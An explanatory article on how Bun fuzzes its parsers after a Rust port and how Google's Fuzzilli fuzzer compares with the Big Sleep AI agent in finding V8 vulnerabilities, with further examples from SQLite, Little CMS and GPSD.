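On 24 May, Sumner announced in a post that a fuzzer was now running continuously on every language parser in Bun. The post is collected in Backlist's *Bun now fuzzes every language parser 24/7 and routes repros to Claude* (2026). A parser reads text in some format and works out its structure. Bun has parsers for JavaScript, TypeScript, CSS, YAML, Markdown and shell scripts, among others.

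The fuzzing is coverage-guided. When an input causes a failure, the fuzzer shortens the input and sends it to Claude, which writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes the failure. A person then reviews the pull request. By 8 July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests.

At 1,000 executions per second, a single machine would need more than three years for that many executions. The average is one pull request for every 6.7 billion executions, but a much shorter campaign could still have found some bugs, because fuzzers usually find the common ones first. Sumner doesn't say when the 15 pull requests appeared.

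He doesn't say what kinds of bugs they were either. In a parser that is mostly safe Rust, one would expect panics, endless loops and inputs that use up all the memory more often than buffer overflows. Mozilla found this when it fuzzed a Rust program that processes crash reports. One bug was a loop that continued until memory ran out, and the developer was fairly confident that the bugs' only security risk was letting someone stop the program. Some of Bun's 15 bugs could still be memory-safety bugs, since its parsers may contain `unsafe` code.

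It's also unclear how many of the bugs came from the port. Sumner mentions no similar fuzzing of the Zig parsers, so some of the bugs could be years old. The team could find out by running the saved inputs on Bun 1.3.14, the last Zig version, but Sumner reports no such comparison.

Most of Bun's memory problems were outside its parsers. Sumner says that memory is fairly easy to manage in a parser, because its working data doesn't outlive the function call. Only one of the 13 entries in his list, a double free in the CSS parser, involved a parser. The use-after-free errors were in code that calls back into JavaScript or runs on several threads at once. Fuzzilli tests that kind of code, but Sumner gives no results from running it on the Rust version. The 100 billion executions therefore provide little evidence about whether the port solved the problem that motivated it.

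### Memory errors that other checks found

Several memory errors were found without the parser fuzzer. A pull request to Bun on 28 May let the borrow checker check the code that joins pieces of text, and in doing so fixed a case where Bun could read a buffer after freeing it. The port is supposed to help in this way, because the compiler can check more of the code each time developers replace a piece of `unsafe` code.

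Another pull request to Bun, on 12 June, fixed a crash in the preview of the Rust version. Several threads were reading a file path from memory that the program had already freed. A 20-line script reproduced the crash. The fix gives the file operation its own copy of the path. An outside contributor also proposed fixes to Bun's handling of error numbers and checked them with Miri.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an `assert`, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves it out of the release build. One such expression did necessary work, so Bun's development server failed to update some pages in the release build even though the debug build worked.

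Another regression exposed an old memory-safety bug. Bun keeps a list of long filenames and adds blocks of memory as the list grows. The Zig version had an off-by-one error that would have written past the end of an array, but only after about 8.4 million filenames. The port contained a placeholder that made each block much smaller, which lowered the limit to 270,272 filenames. Real projects reached that limit, and the Rust version panicked. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have silently written out of bounds. A fuzzer that tries small inputs would be very unlikely to find this bug in either version, just as fuzzers miss overflows that require files of several gigabytes.

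Claude also carried out 11 rounds of security review after the merge. Sumner says the team dealt with the findings but does not give their number or severity.

### After the release

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found the unreleased Bun's version number in it. Sumner says startup became 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is some evidence that the port works well in practice, but it covers only one application, and ordinary use rarely produces the unusual sequences of operations that cause use-after-free errors.

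The first stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3. Not all of them come from the port to Rust, and many are unrelated to memory.

The released program also differs a lot from the one that Claude finished in May. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 changes by Bun's bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen is a disappointed user, but the numbers are a reason to doubt that people are reading most of the new code closely. With so many changes, the May audit and July fuzzing results describe older versions, so nobody outside the team can say how many memory-safety bugs the current one has.

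In October, a flaw turned up in the decoder for Brotli, a compression format. *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it affected Bun, Node.js, several Python packages and the network software Envoy. Researchers showed that an attacker could run their own code on one build of Node.js. The decoder is a separate library that Bun includes, so translating Bun's own code to Rust had not removed the flaw. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) notes that Bun 1.4.4 has an updated decoder.

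## Fuzzing compared with AI code review in Chrome's V8 engine

During the Bun port, Claude's reviewers found a memory-safety bug just by reading code that compiled without errors. A model that can do this might be able to replace fuzzing.

The best evidence comes from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google checks new V8 code with the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the AI agent Big Sleep. In October 2026, Groß compared their results for Project Zero, Google's security research team. He created Fuzzilli, and Google runs both systems, so the evaluation isn't independent.

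### How Fuzzilli writes JavaScript programs

V8's just-in-time (JIT) compilers translate frequently used functions into machine code while a script runs. They make the code faster by leaving out work that seems unnecessary. If a compiler wrongly concludes that an array index is always in range and removes the check, a script can read or write outside the array. The mistake is in the machine code that V8 produces, so rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language wouldn't prevent it.

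AFL's random byte changes are badly suited to finding such bugs. Most of these changes break the script's syntax, so V8 rejects the script before compiling anything. A script with correct syntax can still stop early, for example by calling a method that doesn't exist. According to Fuzzilli's description, reposted by Darknet, a fuzzer that tests JavaScript's built-in functions can wrap its code in a construct that catches such errors. Testing a JIT compiler, however, requires programs that are mostly valid.

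A fuzzer can write each program from scratch using a grammar. Fratric (2021) built a fuzzer of this kind, Domato, which found more than 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, Safari's browser engine. But he reports that for modern JavaScript engines, changing existing programs, guided by code coverage, works better. If each line a fuzzer writes has a 95% chance of being valid, a new 50-line program has only an 8% chance of running to the end, whereas a valid program with one changed line has a 95% chance.

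*FUZZILLI*, the paper that Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) wrote about the fuzzer, concentrates on JIT compilers. Fuzzilli doesn't edit JavaScript directly. It stores each program in an intermediate language, in which every instruction does one simple thing. This example is adapted from one that Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, used to introduce the language:

```
a <- integer 1
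b <- array [a, a, a]
c <- call 'slice' on b with [a]
```

Fuzzilli translates it into JavaScript before running it:

```js
const a = 1;
const b = [a, a, a];
const c = b.slice(a);      // copy the array without its first item
```

To make a new program, Fuzzilli might change 1 to −1, pass `b` to `slice` instead of `a`, or insert instructions from another program. The translation always produces correct syntax, and most small changes to a working program leave it working. Fuzzilli then runs the new program and keeps it if it reaches new code in the engine, much as AFL does. The intermediate language also lets Fuzzilli test several JavaScript engines, as *Using Historical Information for Fuzzing JavaScript Engines* notes.

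Many copies of Fuzzilli run on V8 around the clock, and the first ones usually pick up a change within a few hours.

### How Big Sleep reviews new code

Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, a language model with tools for reading source code and running programs. Once a day, the system prompts the model to review the latest changes to V8 and write a test case that demonstrates any bug it finds. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli send their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes and files the reports. Big Sleep reads the code instead of searching for inputs as a fuzzer does, but it still has to run a program to demonstrate the bug.

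Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world find, a bug in the database SQLite. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable, previously unknown memory-safety bug in such widely used software. They gave the agent, then based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the description and code of a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that the change hadn't fixed. This is easier than an open-ended search, because a program with one mistake often contains similar ones.

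SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 to refer to a row's ID. One function didn't handle −1 correctly. It subtracted one and used the result, −2, as an array index, so it wrote to memory before the start of the array. The agent was looking for a vaguely defined problem nearby, and its test exposed this slightly different one. The agent explained the cause clearly only after the program crashed. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

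Fuzzing had missed the bug partly because OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the SQLite extension that contained it, and another harness used an older version of the function. The team therefore checked that the corpus contained the relevant keywords and ran AFL on the right program, but AFL found nothing in 150 processor-hours. Even with the keywords in its dictionary, AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if the corpus already contained something very close to the crashing input.

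The researchers knew what they were looking for, as Böck did when he fuzzed OpenSSL for Heartbleed. That should have helped the fuzzer, so its failure is more convincing. But AFL is as badly suited to SQL as to JavaScript, and Project Zero itself thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as the agent. The V8 comparison is fairer because Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer.

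### Three counts of the same reports

Groß counted the reports that each system filed from April, when Big Sleep began checking V8 automatically, to September 2026. The leader changes twice, depending on which reports count:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Those classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

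Big Sleep leads the first count partly because it initially reported many problems with V8's configuration. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't yet work properly. These were real bugs but had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's reports and 44% of Fuzzilli's, which puts Fuzzilli far ahead.

Much of that lead probably comes from duplicates. ClusterFuzz recognises a repeated crash by a signature based on the stack trace, but the same bug can produce slightly different traces. On 11 May, for example, it filed a report from Fuzzilli, assigned it to an engineer and closed it later the same day, before any developer had acted on it, because the test case no longer failed. Groß thinks it was a duplicate of another report, whose fix had stopped both crashes.

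Removing only the reports marked as duplicates would have left this report in the count, so Groß also required each report to have at least one fix that referred to it, and he excluded cases in which V8 was working as intended. These two criteria removed 79% of Fuzzilli's remaining reports and 53% of Big Sleep's.

The last count is the most useful of the three, but if both systems report the same bug and the developer's fix mentions only one report, the other system's find isn't counted. Groß calls the result roughly a tie. Two equally good systems could easily end up eight vulnerabilities apart by chance, and the count gives equal weight to minor and critical vulnerabilities.

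### How many bugs both systems can find

To see whether the two systems found the same bugs, Groß first searched the bug tracker for vulnerabilities that both had reported, and found an overlap of 25%. If that is 25% of all distinct vulnerabilities, about 16 were found by both systems, about 21 only by Fuzzilli, and about 29 only by Big Sleep.

This method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug soon after the first report, so the other system may not have time to find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate what share both approaches could find in principle, and got about 60%. The true figure could be lower if the model had learned about some of the older bugs in training.

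A substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches. The configuration problems, for example, are well suited to AI code review. When a safety setting fails to take effect, the program may still run normally, so a fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss the problem.

For memory errors, the difference probably comes from how each system searches. A model can identify an assumption that a function relies on and work out how to violate it, even if random programs would almost never do so. A fuzzer can trigger crashes without a hypothesis about where the bug is, including crashes caused by several ordinary features interacting in a way no reviewer would think to check.

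Groß recommends using both methods, and Google has combined them. Google says Chrome's security team was already using language models in 2023 to improve the coverage and performance of its fuzzing. Google now runs Big Sleep and its repair agent, CodeMender, on all changes to Chrome every 24 hours. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes Google as saying that these tools kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026.

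### A check that looks sound

Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats, had a flaw that is hard to see by reading the code. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* explains it. Before converting an image, the library checks that the pixel format uses the same colour model as the rest of the conversion. Two formats with the same model normally have the same number of channels, such as three for red, green and blue, so the check seems to guarantee that the pixels will fit in the buffer.

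But a format can also contain a wildcard that matches any colour model, in which case the check succeeds without comparing the number of channels. Much later, a function in a different source file relies on that number and reads past the end of the buffer. An AI model that reads only the check will probably treat it as correct and miss the bug.

AddressSanitizer would report the bad read if a fuzzer reached it, but ordinary fuzzing misses this flaw too. The input has to pass the earlier checks and also contain the wrong number of channels. Storing that number causes no error and adds no coverage, so the fuzzer has no feedback to guide it toward the bad read.

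CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, combines the two methods to find such flaws. When its model judges code to be safe, it has to write the reason as an assertion, here that the two formats have the same number of channels. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail, treating values that come closer to breaking it as progress. If the model has wrongly accepted the code, the fuzzer may find a counterexample.

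Imperial College London reports that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI systems on two benchmarks. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed. However, a model that misunderstands the code may write a useless assertion. A failed assertion can also be harmless, and the model may then spend a lot of time and money trying to correct it.

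These assertions can also test later repairs. In GPSD, which processes data from satellite receivers, the number of visible satellites could exceed the size of an array. The developers first corrected one loop that used the number. This stopped the sanitizer's reports, but CODE-AUGUR's assertion still failed because about ten other parts of the program copied the number from incoming data without checking it. The developers had fixed only one symptom of the flaw, as did many of the AI-written patches in PatchBench.

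### Code that had already run millions of times

In 2026, however, Anthropic reported that its model had found an old flaw that automated tests had missed in FFmpeg, the video library. The tests had executed the faulty code millions of times but, as with the 65,000-byte grid, never with the values that make it fail.

At 1,000 executions per second, a fuzzer needs only about an hour for a few million runs, so the example doesn't show that more fuzzing would have failed.

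Code review has a clearer advantage over fuzzing for logic errors, which usually don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for these errors and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

### Cost, and what carries over to generated code

Groß does not give a cost per bug for either system. Google's engineers have done some work to make ClusterFuzz more efficient but have not done similar work on Big Sleep, and they haven't tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. This comparison therefore does not test Kilian and Ingram's claim that AI scanning costs too much for most projects to run continuously.

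Fuzzing can also waste money on extra computing power. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes tests of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, on 54 known vulnerabilities. Jazzer exploited eight of them using three processor cores for 12 hours, and still only eight using 50 cores for 24 hours, which is 33 times as much processor time. Half of the programs had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. Because more computing power alone wasn't helping, the team added AI agents that reason about how an input could reach a dangerous function call.

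People wrote most of V8, so Groß's results apply to generated code only by analogy. V8 has also had years of testing and a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. A newly generated program has usually had neither, so even a simple fuzzer may find easy bugs that V8's developers would have fixed long ago. On the other hand, many programs have no fuzzing harness, and a model can start reading the code without one.

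A model reviewing its own code may miss its mistakes, as the agents that Sun and colleagues tested sometimes did. A fuzzer would be most useful in those cases because it doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the code.
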